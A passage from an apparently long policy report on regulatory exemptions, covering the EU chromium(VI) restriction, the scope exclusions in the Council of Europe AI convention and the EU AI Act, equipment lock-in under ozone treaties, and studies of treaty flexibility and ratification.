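Small companies have a stronger reason to complain about cost, because they have to pay for the analysis of alternatives even though an aircraft or car maker often specifies the coating they must use. The Commission encourages users to apply together if they use the substance in the same way and control exposure similarly. Joint applications spread the cost and keep the evidence specific enough to assess, but the companies still have to find one another and agree on common standards.

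### The move to a restriction

The EU is now preparing to remove chromium(VI) from the authorisation system. ECHA has proposed a restriction, a general rule that applies to every user without individual applications. According to ChemLinked's summary, the proposal would allow six categories of use under limits on workers' exposure and emissions, with an 18-month transition. Officials also assessed a broad ban on use and a narrower ban on decorative plating.

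The restriction would cover 13 chromium(VI) compounds, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). SEAC agreed a draft opinion and consulted on it from June to August 2026. In November it adopted a final opinion in favour of restricting these compounds, TASR's *Európska chemická agentúra podporila obmedzenia večných chemikálií* reported. The Commission must still propose the rule, and the member states must vote on it.

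*Evropská komise prodloužila platnost stávajících povolení k používání látek obsahujících šestimocný chrom* (2026), an article in the Czech trade publication Průmyslová ekologie, reports that the Commission has extended 88 existing chromium authorisations, which spares most holders from preparing review reports. CDX gives the new end date as 1 July 2030. Průmyslová ekologie expects the restriction by the end of 2028. If the EU adopted it then, an 18-month transition would finish at about the time the extended authorisations end. A new authorisation for an automotive use, which the European Commission (2026) published in February, also ends on 1 July 2030.

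The extensions avoid a lot of paperwork for authorisations that the restriction should soon replace. But they also give 88 authorisations more time without a fresh case for each, even though review periods are meant to make holders show that they still need the substance. If the restriction is delayed beyond 2028, the Commission will face pressure to extend the authorisations again.

A restriction shifts the burden of proof from the applicant to the authorities, who must show an unacceptable risk that requires EU-wide action. A plating company that meets the limits can keep using the substance without showing that it lacks an alternative. For the permitted categories, a temporary exemption would in effect become a permanent exclusion from the ban, subject to safety conditions.

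Workers may still be better off, because exposure limits would apply to every site, including those that now rely on an undecided application with no conditions attached. In its summary *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of chromium VI substances*, the consultancy Sagentia expected high-volume users to struggle with the emission limits whichever option the EU chose. Some would then have to choose between buying better equipment and switching to a different coating. A user that could meet the limits cheaply would have little legal reason to switch.

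Missing evidence can help users under this procedure, as in the EU's planned restriction on PFAS, a family of more than 10,000 long-lasting chemicals that repel water and grease. SEAC did not assess eight sectors in detail, including military uses, explosives and printing. It recommended a time-limited exemption for all PFAS uses in those sectors until they are evaluated, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026). Under the lead chromate rulings, an applicant with an equally incomplete case would not get authorisation.

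The EU has meanwhile dropped its full revision of REACH, so the authorisation procedure itself will probably stay as it is. The Commission announced the revision in 2020 and postponed it several times, and the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. In April 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall said the proposal would not go ahead, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission plans to amend the law's technical annexes instead, which it can do without Parliament's usual role in lawmaking.

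The industry association Cefic had pressed the Commission not to reopen the law. El Español cites an estimate by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of lobbying, that large chemical companies and their associations declare spending about €46.5 million a year on lobbying, about 60% more than in 2020. Some environmentalists also feared a revision. A lawyer at ClientEarth said reopening REACH risked dismantling it, according to Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*.

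The authorisation procedure will therefore remain, but it will no longer cover the substances behind most recent applications. With far fewer applications to handle, the Commission would find it harder to blame late decisions on its workload.

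## Exclusions in the Council of Europe AI convention and the EU AI Act

Most users excluded from the first European rules on AI don't have to justify their exclusion, unlike companies that want to keep using a substance banned under REACH. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. The EU completed its own AI Act at almost the same time (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025, *Regulating AI from Europe*).

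The Council of Europe convention requires governments to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use or regulate AI. The EU AI Act bans a few practices and sets conditions for many others. Neither bans advanced AI, but governments still bargained over whom the rules would cover, and some threatened not to sign the convention unless it left companies out.

The concession in the Council of Europe convention has so far won a US signature but no ratification. The EU AI Act requires police to get authorisation before using live facial recognition and to report its use, but nobody reviews uses that a government classes as national security.

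### What Article 3 leaves out

Article 3 of the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, sets its scope. Every party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. Council of Europe (2024), the official explanatory report, describes how the article treats everyone else:

- **Other companies.** A government must address the risks from their AI, but it can choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies and can change it later.
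- **National security.** A government doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Other international law still applies. Ordinary policing stays within the treaty unless national security is at stake.
- **Research and development.** The treaty leaves out systems that are not yet available for use, as long as testing them could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
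- **National defence.** The treaty doesn't apply at all.

National security, research and defence are scope exclusions. The rule on companies is harder to classify, because a government that chooses the weaker option still has a duty and must say publicly how it will meet that duty. No expert body has to agree that the government's measures are appropriate.

### Who asked for each concession

Nobody had to bargain over defence. The Council of Europe's founding statute already puts defence outside its remit, and the drafters copied the wording.

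The dispute over companies was the most serious. The United States wanted the treaty to cover them only where a government opted in. In January 2024 the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Their condition was much more explicit than South Africa's on DDT or Saudi Arabia's on air conditioning.

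The American threat was also credible. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a history based partly on interviews, explains that Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and that President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators therefore had little domestic authority to accept binding rules for companies.

The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. But the European Commission and many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide membership than strict wording. Squire Patton Boggs (2024) noted that European countries wanted American support because the leading AI companies are in the United States. The EU also gave up little by compromising, since the AI Act would bind companies in Europe regardless of the treaty's terms.

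The final text is closer to the American position, though the Commission won the requirement that each party declare its choice. Every party has to address the risks from private AI, so Hoxtell goes a little too far in describing the outcome as an exemption for most private-sector activities. But a government can meet this duty with voluntary measures, so the practical difference may be small.

The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way.

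The research exclusion caused less trouble. Campaigners wanted firm duties from the design stage onwards, while officials feared that rules on early research would stifle innovation. The compromise covers the whole life of an AI system in principle but leaves out most work done before anyone can use it.

### What the critics objected to

Campaign groups argued that most of AI's risks to human rights come from systems that companies design and use, so a treaty that left companies out could become symbolic. They also feared that governments would use national security as a cover for abuses. Their influence was limited because governments had shut them out of the drafting group, but they did help secure wording that requires security activities outside the treaty's scope to respect international human rights law.

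The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when ratifying it. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the assembly also proposed limiting governments' ability to restrict the treaty on national security grounds. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which had staff in the EU delegation, warned that the draft was too general.

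Companies raised few objections. Hoxtell reports that their attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after a working draft came out in July 2023. American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, and European ones expected to face the AI Act anyway. This supports the critics' view that the treaty would change little for companies, at least directly.

### Who signed and who ratified

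By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

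Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies.

| Signatory | Declaration under Article 3 |
|---|---|
| Norway | Will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies |
| European Union | Will apply them through the AI Act; other EU law may also contribute |
| Ukraine | Will take other appropriate measures |
| The other 18 | None so far |

All five governments that had threatened to stay out of the treaty signed it. Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. None of the five has ratified it or made a declaration.

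Ukraine is therefore the only signatory that has formally chosen the weaker option, and it was not among the five. As with the chlorpyrifos exemptions, a concession made to win over some governments is open to all of them. Ukraine might have accepted full coverage if the treaty had required it, or it might not have signed.

### Whether the concession won American participation

Hoxtell, citing an interview, thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify the convention under President Trump, who also rescinded Biden's executive order. The weaker rule on companies remains in the text even though the American administration that negotiated it has left office. The United States likewise won concessions in the Stockholm Convention, which it never ratified.

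*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before ratifying. This still leaves the United States free to ignore most of the detailed duties. The article also describes the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's idea of "expressive hard law", a binding treaty that for now works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign it can gain a reputation for supporting human rights without immediately having to change their domestic rules.

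No country has ratified the treaty, so the missing American ratification doesn't prove that the concession failed. Norway signed on the first day and wants companies fully covered, so the dispute over companies can't explain its delay. Portfolio suggests that domestic approval takes time and that some governments may be wary of the conference of parties, which would start interpreting the treaty once it took effect. Two years is also a short time for a treaty, since Saudi Arabia took about nine years to join the Kigali Amendment.

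Still, the concession on companies has so far brought only signatures, not ratifications, from the governments that demanded it. The national security exclusion has been more successful, since the EU needed it and then ratified the treaty. If the United States never joins, the treaty will have weakened its rule on companies without gaining American participation. Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom could still justify the concession by ratifying. The drafters expected governments that choose the weaker option to develop their approach over time, but set no date for reviewing that choice.

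### Military and national security uses under the AI Act

Like REACH authorisations, the AI Act's exclusions can't persuade a state to join, though they could help to win votes for the law.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but didn't mention national security. According to Hoxtell, member states argued that all security, intelligence and defence uses had to stay outside it, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to them. The final Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them.

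The word "exclusively" limits the EU AI Act's exclusion. If an intelligence service passes a surveillance system to the police for use against ordinary crime, the Act applies to the police use. But the service doesn't have to register the system or report its own use, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the service had stayed within the exclusion.

Once the member states had secured this exclusion in EU law, the Commission could not agree to cover national security in the treaty, even though the United States was asking for it to be covered.

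### Live facial recognition by police

The Act treats ordinary policing more strictly. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which usually means matching faces from live cameras against a database. The ban has exceptions for three purposes:

- Searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
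- Preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to people's lives or safety.
- Finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The Commission proposed a ban with exceptions in 2021. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to remove the exceptions, but member states insisted on keeping some. France led the governments that wanted more freedom for police and security services, according to a January 2025 investigation by the journalists' group Investigate Europe.

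Police can rely on the exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing them to. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They must notify the national regulators of each use. The regulators report every year to the Commission, which publishes combined figures.

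These conditions resemble the yearly review of methyl bromide, except that police need approval for each use and a judge can refuse it. The conditions also produce a count of uses and refusals, which the national security exclusion does not. But a low count would be hard to interpret. Police might be using the technology sparingly, their country might not have passed the necessary law, or they might be searching recorded footage instead, which the ban doesn't cover.

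Suppose the authorities want to find a terrorism suspect in a railway station. If the police run the search, they need approval and have to report it. If an intelligence service runs it for national security purposes, the EU AI Act doesn't apply, although national law and human rights treaties still do. Stricter conditions on police give a government more reason to use the national security exclusion. The Council of Europe convention has the same weakness, because it covers policing only when national security isn't at stake.

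### Research and testing

The AI Act excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes most research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore do much of its work on a new system before the Act's duties apply.

This is easier to justify for a hiring tool, which does most of its harm once employers use it, than for a system that could cause harm during development. The treaty's research exclusion is narrower as written because it doesn't cover testing that could interfere with human rights. But the developer or its government would have to recognise that risk in advance, and the treaty doesn't require an outside check.

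### Systems already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act gives lighter treatment to AI that was on the market before its rules took effect. As adopted in 2024, it set these terms:

| Existing AI | Treatment |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Covered only if their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
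| Parts of the EU's large border, visa and police databases in use before 2 August 2027 | Must comply by the end of 2030 |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |

High-risk systems include tools for choosing job applicants or assessing credit. A private company can keep using an old high-risk system indefinitely without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. The makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, received two more years to comply but no permanent exclusion.

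In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus also moved the Article 111 cut-off to match the new dates. A matching cut-off would exempt more systems as well as give companies more time to comply. For example, a hiring tool launched in 2027, which the old dates would have covered, would be exempt until someone significantly redesigned it.

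Suppose, for illustration, that companies launch 100 high-risk systems a month and significantly redesign a fifth of the remaining exempt ones each year. Sixteen more months would exempt another 1,600 systems, and about 820 of them would still be exempt three years later. The real number may fall faster because developers update AI software often. But a company that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to keep each update small, and regulators would have to decide when a series of small changes amounted to a significant one.

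The delay also affects the treaty, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to companies through the AI Act. EU Monitor shows that the Commission had planned this when it proposed ratification in 2025. If the treaty takes effect before December 2027, the EU will be covering companies through a law whose high-risk duties have not yet begun.

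## How equipment, stocks and past investment keep exempted users in place

Like the EU AI Act, chemical treaties often exempt equipment already in use, because owners would lose money by replacing it early. The exemption can end on its own as the equipment wears out, but it can also lock users in, making them likely to ask for more time.

Exempted users keep relying on a banned substance for four main reasons: their equipment has years of life left, they hold stockpiles, they have already invested in factories and skills, and they organise politically. A shrinking market pushes them to switch by making the substance more expensive and harder to get. During the phase-out of HCFCs, the ozone-depleting refrigerants that HFCs replaced, most factories outside China stopped using them years before the deadline, but owners of existing machines still need the gas.

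### Equipment with years of life left

Suppose someone bought an air conditioner for $10,000 eight years ago and expects it to last 20 years. If its value falls evenly, by $500 a year, it is now worth $6,000. Replacing it today means writing off that $6,000, less anything the owner gets for scrap.

Suppose a new model costs the same and saves $300 a year on electricity and repairs. A first-time buyer should choose it. But the existing owner would lose $6,000 by switching and save only $3,600 over the next 12 years, so it makes sense to wait. Switching now pays only if the new model saves more than $500 a year. Experts who review only whether a good alternative is on sale would miss the owner's loss.

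The terms of an exemption determine how many owners end up in this position. Suppose a country has 100 of these machines, evenly spread in age, and owners replace the five that wear out each year. The table compares two exemptions that start in 2020.

| | All use exempt until 2030, including new machines | Only machines installed by 2020 exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Machines running in 2030 | 100 | 50 |
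| Last machine wears out | 2050 | 2040 |
| Total use after 2020 | 2,000 machine-years | 1,000 machine-years |
| Loss if owners scrap every machine in 2030 | $500,000 | $125,000 |

The exemption for all use formally ends in 2030, but owners would then still have 100 working machines with an average of ten years left. The parties could impose a $500,000 loss on the owners or let the machines run until 2050. Under the narrower exemption, use falls from the first year. Both periods are shorter for equipment that wears out faster, such as data-centre chips.

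An exemption for installed equipment may need a final date, because machines fail at unpredictable times and an owner who can't buy another of the same kind has a reason to keep repairing the old one.

### Stocks, factories and skills

A stockpile makes continued use cheap because someone has already paid to produce the substance. The holder gains by selling at almost any price, especially if the alternative is paying to destroy it. Users who expect a ban can also stock up in advance. At the end of 2004, American companies held more methyl bromide than their entire exemption for 2005.

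Developing countries have a growing problem with old refrigerants that they can neither use nor destroy. Cuba converted a cement kiln to destroy such gases but could not keep it running fast enough because of its economic difficulties, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's report of a July 2025 meeting. Undestroyed gas can leak or return to the market. Nobody knows how much there is, and in November 2025 the parties asked TEAP for a global estimate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Technicians can clean some of this gas and use it to service old machines without any new production.

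Past investment matters most to manufacturers. To change refrigerants, a company that makes air conditioners may have to redesign its products, rebuild a production line and get new safety approvals, and installers need new training. Propane has been slow to reach the market in split air conditioners, whose indoor and outdoor parts an installer connects on site. It is much more flammable than the common refrigerant HFC-32, so safety standards allow only small quantities. Leaks are also more likely than in a unit sealed and tested at the factory. Aircraft makers had to certify adhesives without UV-328. They also had no certified replacement for halon 1301 in July 2025 and would need at least three or four years after resuming tests, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

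A company may also delay because it fears that regulators will ban the replacement too. TEAP told the same meeting that possible bans on PFAS, which include some newer refrigerants, were already delaying investment. A factory that might have to convert twice can save money by waiting until the rules are clear.

### Few users with much to lose

Suppose ending an exemption would benefit each of a million people by $1 and cost each of ten companies $50,000. The total benefit is twice the total cost, but only the companies have a good reason to send someone to the negotiations. As users with cheap alternatives stop relying on the exemption, those who remain have more to lose on average and can organise more easily.

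A smaller group of exempted users also has fewer workers and voters behind it, and costs less to compensate. Companies that have already switched may lobby against the exemption, particularly if they compete with the exempted users or sell the alternative. The remaining users are therefore most likely to lobby successfully when no competitor loses from their exemption.

### When the old substance becomes scarce

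Every user who leaves makes the market smaller for the rest. Suppose a plant has fixed costs of $10 million a year and spends another $2 on each kilogram of gas. To cover its costs, it must charge $4 a kilogram if it sells 5,000 tonnes a year, and $22 if sales fall to 500 tonnes.

That increase may still not persuade the owner to replace the air conditioner. A machine that needs two kilograms of gas a year would cost $36 more to run, so a new model would save $336 instead of $300, still well short of $500. The plant closing is a greater threat to the owner, because without a supply of gas, a single large leak could make the machine worthless.

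Exempted users' risk of losing their supply depends partly on who else buys the substance. Chemical companies use HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, as a raw material for other products, and it makes up about half of all the ozone-depleting substances used this way. The Montreal Protocol doesn't limit this use, so HCFC-22 plants can stay open after the phase-out. No similar demand supported production of the medical-grade CFCs that inhaler makers needed, and by 2009 the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) was warning about supplies.

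### The HCFC servicing allowance

In 2007 the parties brought forward the end of HCFC use in developing countries to 2030 but left a small allowance, known as the servicing tail. Each country may consume an average of 2.5% of its baseline a year over 2030–2040, so it can use more at first and less later. The allowance was originally for refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that already existed on 1 January 2030.

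The case for some allowance is strong because most of the demand for HCFCs in developing countries other than China in 2024 came from machines that people already owned. EIA (2025), another briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that servicing refrigeration equipment accounted for 58% of developing countries' HCFC consumption that year, and almost 94% when China is excluded.

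The allowance is also tight. EIA puts the 2025 limit for developing countries at 11,635 ODP tonnes, a unit that weights each gas by its effect on the ozone layer. That limit is 32.5% of the baseline, so the 2.5% allowance is about 895 ODP tonnes a year, a thirteenth of the 2025 limit. Countries will have to retire machines, reduce leaks or recover far more gas to manage on that amount.

Stocks could make the adjustment much easier. EIA estimates that past over-production could supply 1.7 years of consumption at the 2025 limit, or about 19,800 ODP tonnes. The whole allowance for the 2030s is about 8,950 ODP tonnes, less than half of that surplus. But some of the surplus may have leaked, and the rest may be in the wrong countries or too contaminated to use. The parties would need to know how much is usable to work out how much new production the allowance requires.

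The parties reviewed the HCFC allowance in July 2025. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, every representative who spoke wanted to keep it, because much of the equipment was built to last and its owners couldn't quickly replace or adapt it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin names eight of the countries, including China, Bangladesh and Argentina. Argentina had no way to modify the refrigeration on its fishing boats, and Indonesia still had HCFC fire protection in office buildings. The parties closed the item without making a decision or requesting a new study from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), whose last comprehensive assessment dated from 2022.

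The unanimity could reflect need, a lack of organised opposition, or both. An earlier review suggests that such allowances tend to widen. After the parties examined a similar 0.5% allowance for developed countries in 2015, they added more uses for everyone. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the developing countries' allowance now also covers fire-protection equipment existing on 1 January 2030, solvents for making rocket engines, and an aerosol for treating burns. The solvents and the aerosol are not used to keep old machines running. But the 2.5% limit did not rise, so all the uses must share the same quantity.

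The cut-off date may cause trouble later, because a machine installed in late 2029 could last until 2049, about ten years after the allowance ends. Its owner would then depend on recovered gas or have a reason to ask for an extension. Help with replacement will also be scarce by then. TEAP expects the Multilateral Fund to need $83 million to $96 million for HCFC work in 2030–32, far less than in the previous three years, and nothing in 2033–35.

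### Paying factories to convert twice

Under the Kigali Amendment, many manufacturers that had already replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs must convert again. Decision XXVIII/2 makes them eligible for Multilateral Fund money on the same terms as companies converting for the first time.

The rule even covers some companies that switched from HCFCs to strongly warming HFCs after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment. They qualify if they switched under a plan the Fund had already approved, or at their own expense before 2025. If a company moves to a less strongly warming HFC with the Fund's help because nothing better exists, it can get money again if it later has to convert to meet the final limit.

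Without this rule, a company that gave up HCFCs promptly would have to pay for its second conversion, while one that delayed could get funding to move straight to the final alternative. Other companies would learn to delay next time. The drawback is that converting twice costs more. If each of the two conversions costs $1 million and a direct one would have cost $1.2 million, going through HFCs adds $800,000. That may still be worthwhile if it ended the use of HCFCs years earlier, or if no direct alternative existed at the time.

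The cut-off dates for new factory capacity are harder to defend. They are 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 1 January 2024 for group 2, the ten countries with the later timetable. The parties adopted the amendment in October 2016, so a company could keep adding HFC capacity for more than three years, or more than seven in group 2, and still have it count for funding. The later dates helped countries whose demand for cooling was growing quickly, but they also made it less risky for companies to invest in equipment that the treaty would soon make obsolete.

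### Spare parts for vehicles and aircraft

Spare-part exemptions keep a substance in production to maintain products that already contain it. In 2017, the Stockholm Convention's parties listed decaBDE, a flame retardant used in plastics and textiles, but allowed its use in certain parts for vehicles no longer in mass production. That exemption ends when the vehicles reach the end of their service life or in 2036, whichever comes first. The number of vehicles that need the parts can only fall, since nobody is mass-producing these models any more.

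The aircraft exemption is looser. It allows decaBDE in spare parts until the end of an aircraft's service life, provided the manufacturer applied for type approval before December 2018 and received it before December 2022. Type approval covers a design, which a manufacturer may build for decades. If the last aircraft of an approved type leaves the factory in 2040 and flies for 25 years, its operator could still use the exemption in 2065.

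Before a set date, manufacturers could instead make and store all the spare parts they expect to need. Production of the chemical could then stop much earlier, but the companies would have to forecast demand, and some parts deteriorate in storage.

### Users who left early

The HCFC figures suggest that manufacturers outside China largely stopped using the gas before they had to. Refindustry reports that developing countries as a group are ahead of their scheduled cuts. A factory can change refrigerants when it introduces a new model, without scrapping machines already sold, and the Multilateral Fund can pay for the conversion. HFC models were already on the market. But consumption figures don't show whether a factory converted, closed or lost its customers to a Chinese competitor.

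Inhaler makers are preparing to stop using HFCs, even though the Kigali Amendment doesn't ban their use in medicine. TEAP warned in 2025 that both HFC propellants might be unavailable in medical grade after 2030. Companies can't easily stockpile them because of limits on how much propellant they can keep for medical use and for how long. They have to start switching early because a new inhaler needs clinical tests and regulatory approval before it can go on sale.

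Unlike the owner of an HCFC air conditioner, an inhaler company can't rely on old stocks or on a large industrial market to keep its supplier in business. Patients replace their inhalers regularly, so they don't have to scrap a long-lived machine when the company changes propellant.

### Terms that limit lock-in

Limiting an exemption to installed equipment works best if the cut-off date is no later than the day the parties announce it, because otherwise buyers can rush to install machines that qualify. Governments also need a way to tell old machines from new ones, such as a register of serial numbers that technicians check before adding gas. The cut-off should apply to individual machines, since a rule based on approved designs lets manufacturers keep making machines that qualify.

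The same date could apply to factories. If a government can't ban new capacity outright, it can at least refuse to compensate anyone who builds it after that date.

Governments should also require companies to declare their stocks before the parties approve new production. A new EU law requires facilities that clean used refrigerant to register and report every year. The first reports, for 2024, showed about 250% more reclaimed gas than before, partly because more companies reported, so previous totals had probably been too low. Companies may hide stocks if declaring them reduces their allowance, but a ban on selling any stock left undeclared after a deadline would give them a reason to report it.

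Governments can use buy-outs to retire the equipment that remains. A government could offer the owner of the air conditioner $6,000 with 12 years left and $500 less each year after that, so that waiting would not bring a better offer. The Multilateral Fund can already compensate producers of HFCs for lost profits, displaced workers and the cost of dismantling plants. Its list of eligible servicing costs includes training, tools and recycling, but not new machines for customers. An early cut-off for new machines would make buy-outs cheaper. In the example of 100 machines, buying out every owner in 2030 would cost $125,000 if the exemption had stopped admitting new machines in 2020, and $500,000 if it had not.

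## What comparisons across many treaties show about flexibility and ratification

Political scientists have compared many agreements to find out whether flexible terms bring in more members. Their findings give some support to the claim that exemptions win participation, but most of the studies examine amendment rules, vague wording or trade safeguards, not exemptions for particular uses.

The 1997 landmine treaty is the clearest case of a conference refusing the exemptions a powerful state wanted. It still attracted 166 members, but the countries that hold most of the remaining mines have not joined, and five members have left since December 2025.

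### Why governments obey shallow treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) wrote *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* in response to researchers they called the managerial school. These researchers had found that governments usually keep their treaty promises without any threat of punishment. They blamed most breaches on vague rules, weak administrations or economic shocks, and recommended help instead of sanctions.

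Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved little, because governments choose their treaties and rarely negotiate one they expect to break. High compliance could simply mean that the treaties were easy to follow, so they proposed judging a treaty by its depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

A treaty that requires more of its members makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a stronger deterrent. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each responds to a breach by raising its tariffs again for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

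Exemptions directly reduce a treaty's depth. Methyl bromide exemptions, for example, allowed the United States to comply with the first year of the ban with almost no further cut. Exemptions can therefore improve a treaty's membership and compliance even when the treaty achieves very little. Depth is hard to measure because doing so requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty, and Downs and colleagues called the available estimates crude.

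### What it should cost to use an exemption

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models trade agreements between governments that can't predict how much political pressure they will face. An escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend an obligation if it accepts a penalty the parties agreed in advance. In the model, such clauses make agreements easier to reach and help them last longer, as long as the penalty is neither too small nor too large.

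Suppose suspending a rule is worth 1 to a government in nine years out of ten and 20 in the tenth, when an important industry is in crisis. If there is no penalty for suspension, the government suspends the rule every year. If the penalty is 5, it suspends the rule only in the crisis year. If the penalty is 30, it never suspends the rule, and in the crisis it may break the rule or leave the treaty.

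A cost can also help reveal who needs protection. Davis, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studies trade remedies as a way for governments to find out which industries are in real difficulty.

Losing Multilateral Fund support under the hot-climate exemption was a cost of this kind. But the theory fits most exemptions only loosely, because an escape clause deals with unexpected trouble, while an exemption for spare parts or old refrigerators covers a need known from the start.

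### When more members need not mean weaker rules

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that the trade-off many researchers assume between broad membership and deep commitments follows from an unstated premise that all members must adopt the same policy. For example, if eleven states vote on a common pollution limit, the sixth-strictest decides the result. If only the five strictest join, the third-strictest decides it, and the limit is lower.

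The conflict disappears in Gilligan's model when each state can have its own limit. In his example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit two. State 1 proposes the terms.

| Pollution | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
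| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

State 5 cuts its pollution by only a third, but states 2, 3 and 4 cut theirs by 89%, because they will do more in return for state 5's reduction. Admitting the reluctant state on easy terms makes the treaty broader and deeper.

State 5 would still prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. It joins because, in the model, no treaty can start until every invited state accepts. Most real treaties take effect once enough states have ratified, so a reluctant state can stay out and still benefit. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation.

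His result also depends on giving easy terms only to the states that need them. The Kigali Amendment comes close to this because it limits an exemption to 34 listed hot countries. An exemption open to every party, like those for chlorpyrifos, brings back much of the conflict between wide participation and strict obligations.

### What the statistical studies measured

Boockmann and Thurner (2002), in *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, examined 400 texts, made up of 102 treaties and their protocols, annexes and other parts. They defined flexibility as rules for amending a treaty and for settling disputes about its meaning. A third of the main treaty texts allowed amendments by qualified majority. Texts with easier amendment rules were more likely to provide for binding arbitration, which may protect states that lose a vote.

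They didn't test whether flexible treaties attract more members, so their findings are more useful for understanding how exemptions change after a treaty is in force. Only 3% of main treaty texts allowed changes to take effect automatically unless enough members objected, compared with 17% of annexes and similar texts and 71% of appendices to annexes. Exemptions are usually in annexes, so governments can often add or remove them more easily than they can change the main rules.

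In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) did test membership. They counted the ratifications that 211 global environmental treaties and protocols had received by 2006, and recorded whether each text had certain features. Their statistical model controlled for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
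|---|---|
| Specific, quantified targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

The result for targets fits the idea that demanding treaties discourage some states from joining. Monitoring and enforcement provisions didn't seem to deter states, but Bernauer and colleagues couldn't rule out that most of them are too weak to matter. They concluded that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

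The study didn't record exemptions, so it can't show whether they offset the 30% loss associated with targets. It also left out amendments, through which most of the Stockholm Convention's exemptions arose. Assistance to developing countries is associated with about seven and a half times as many ratifications, but the money probably didn't cause all of that difference, because negotiators tend to offer such help in treaties they want nearly every government to join.

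Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, came closer to testing an exemption. They studied antidumping rules, which let a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) impose extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. A country needs its own antidumping law to use these rules, so only some governments have this flexibility. Countries with such a law were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. These estimates include a statistical correction for the fact that joining also encourages countries to pass antidumping laws.

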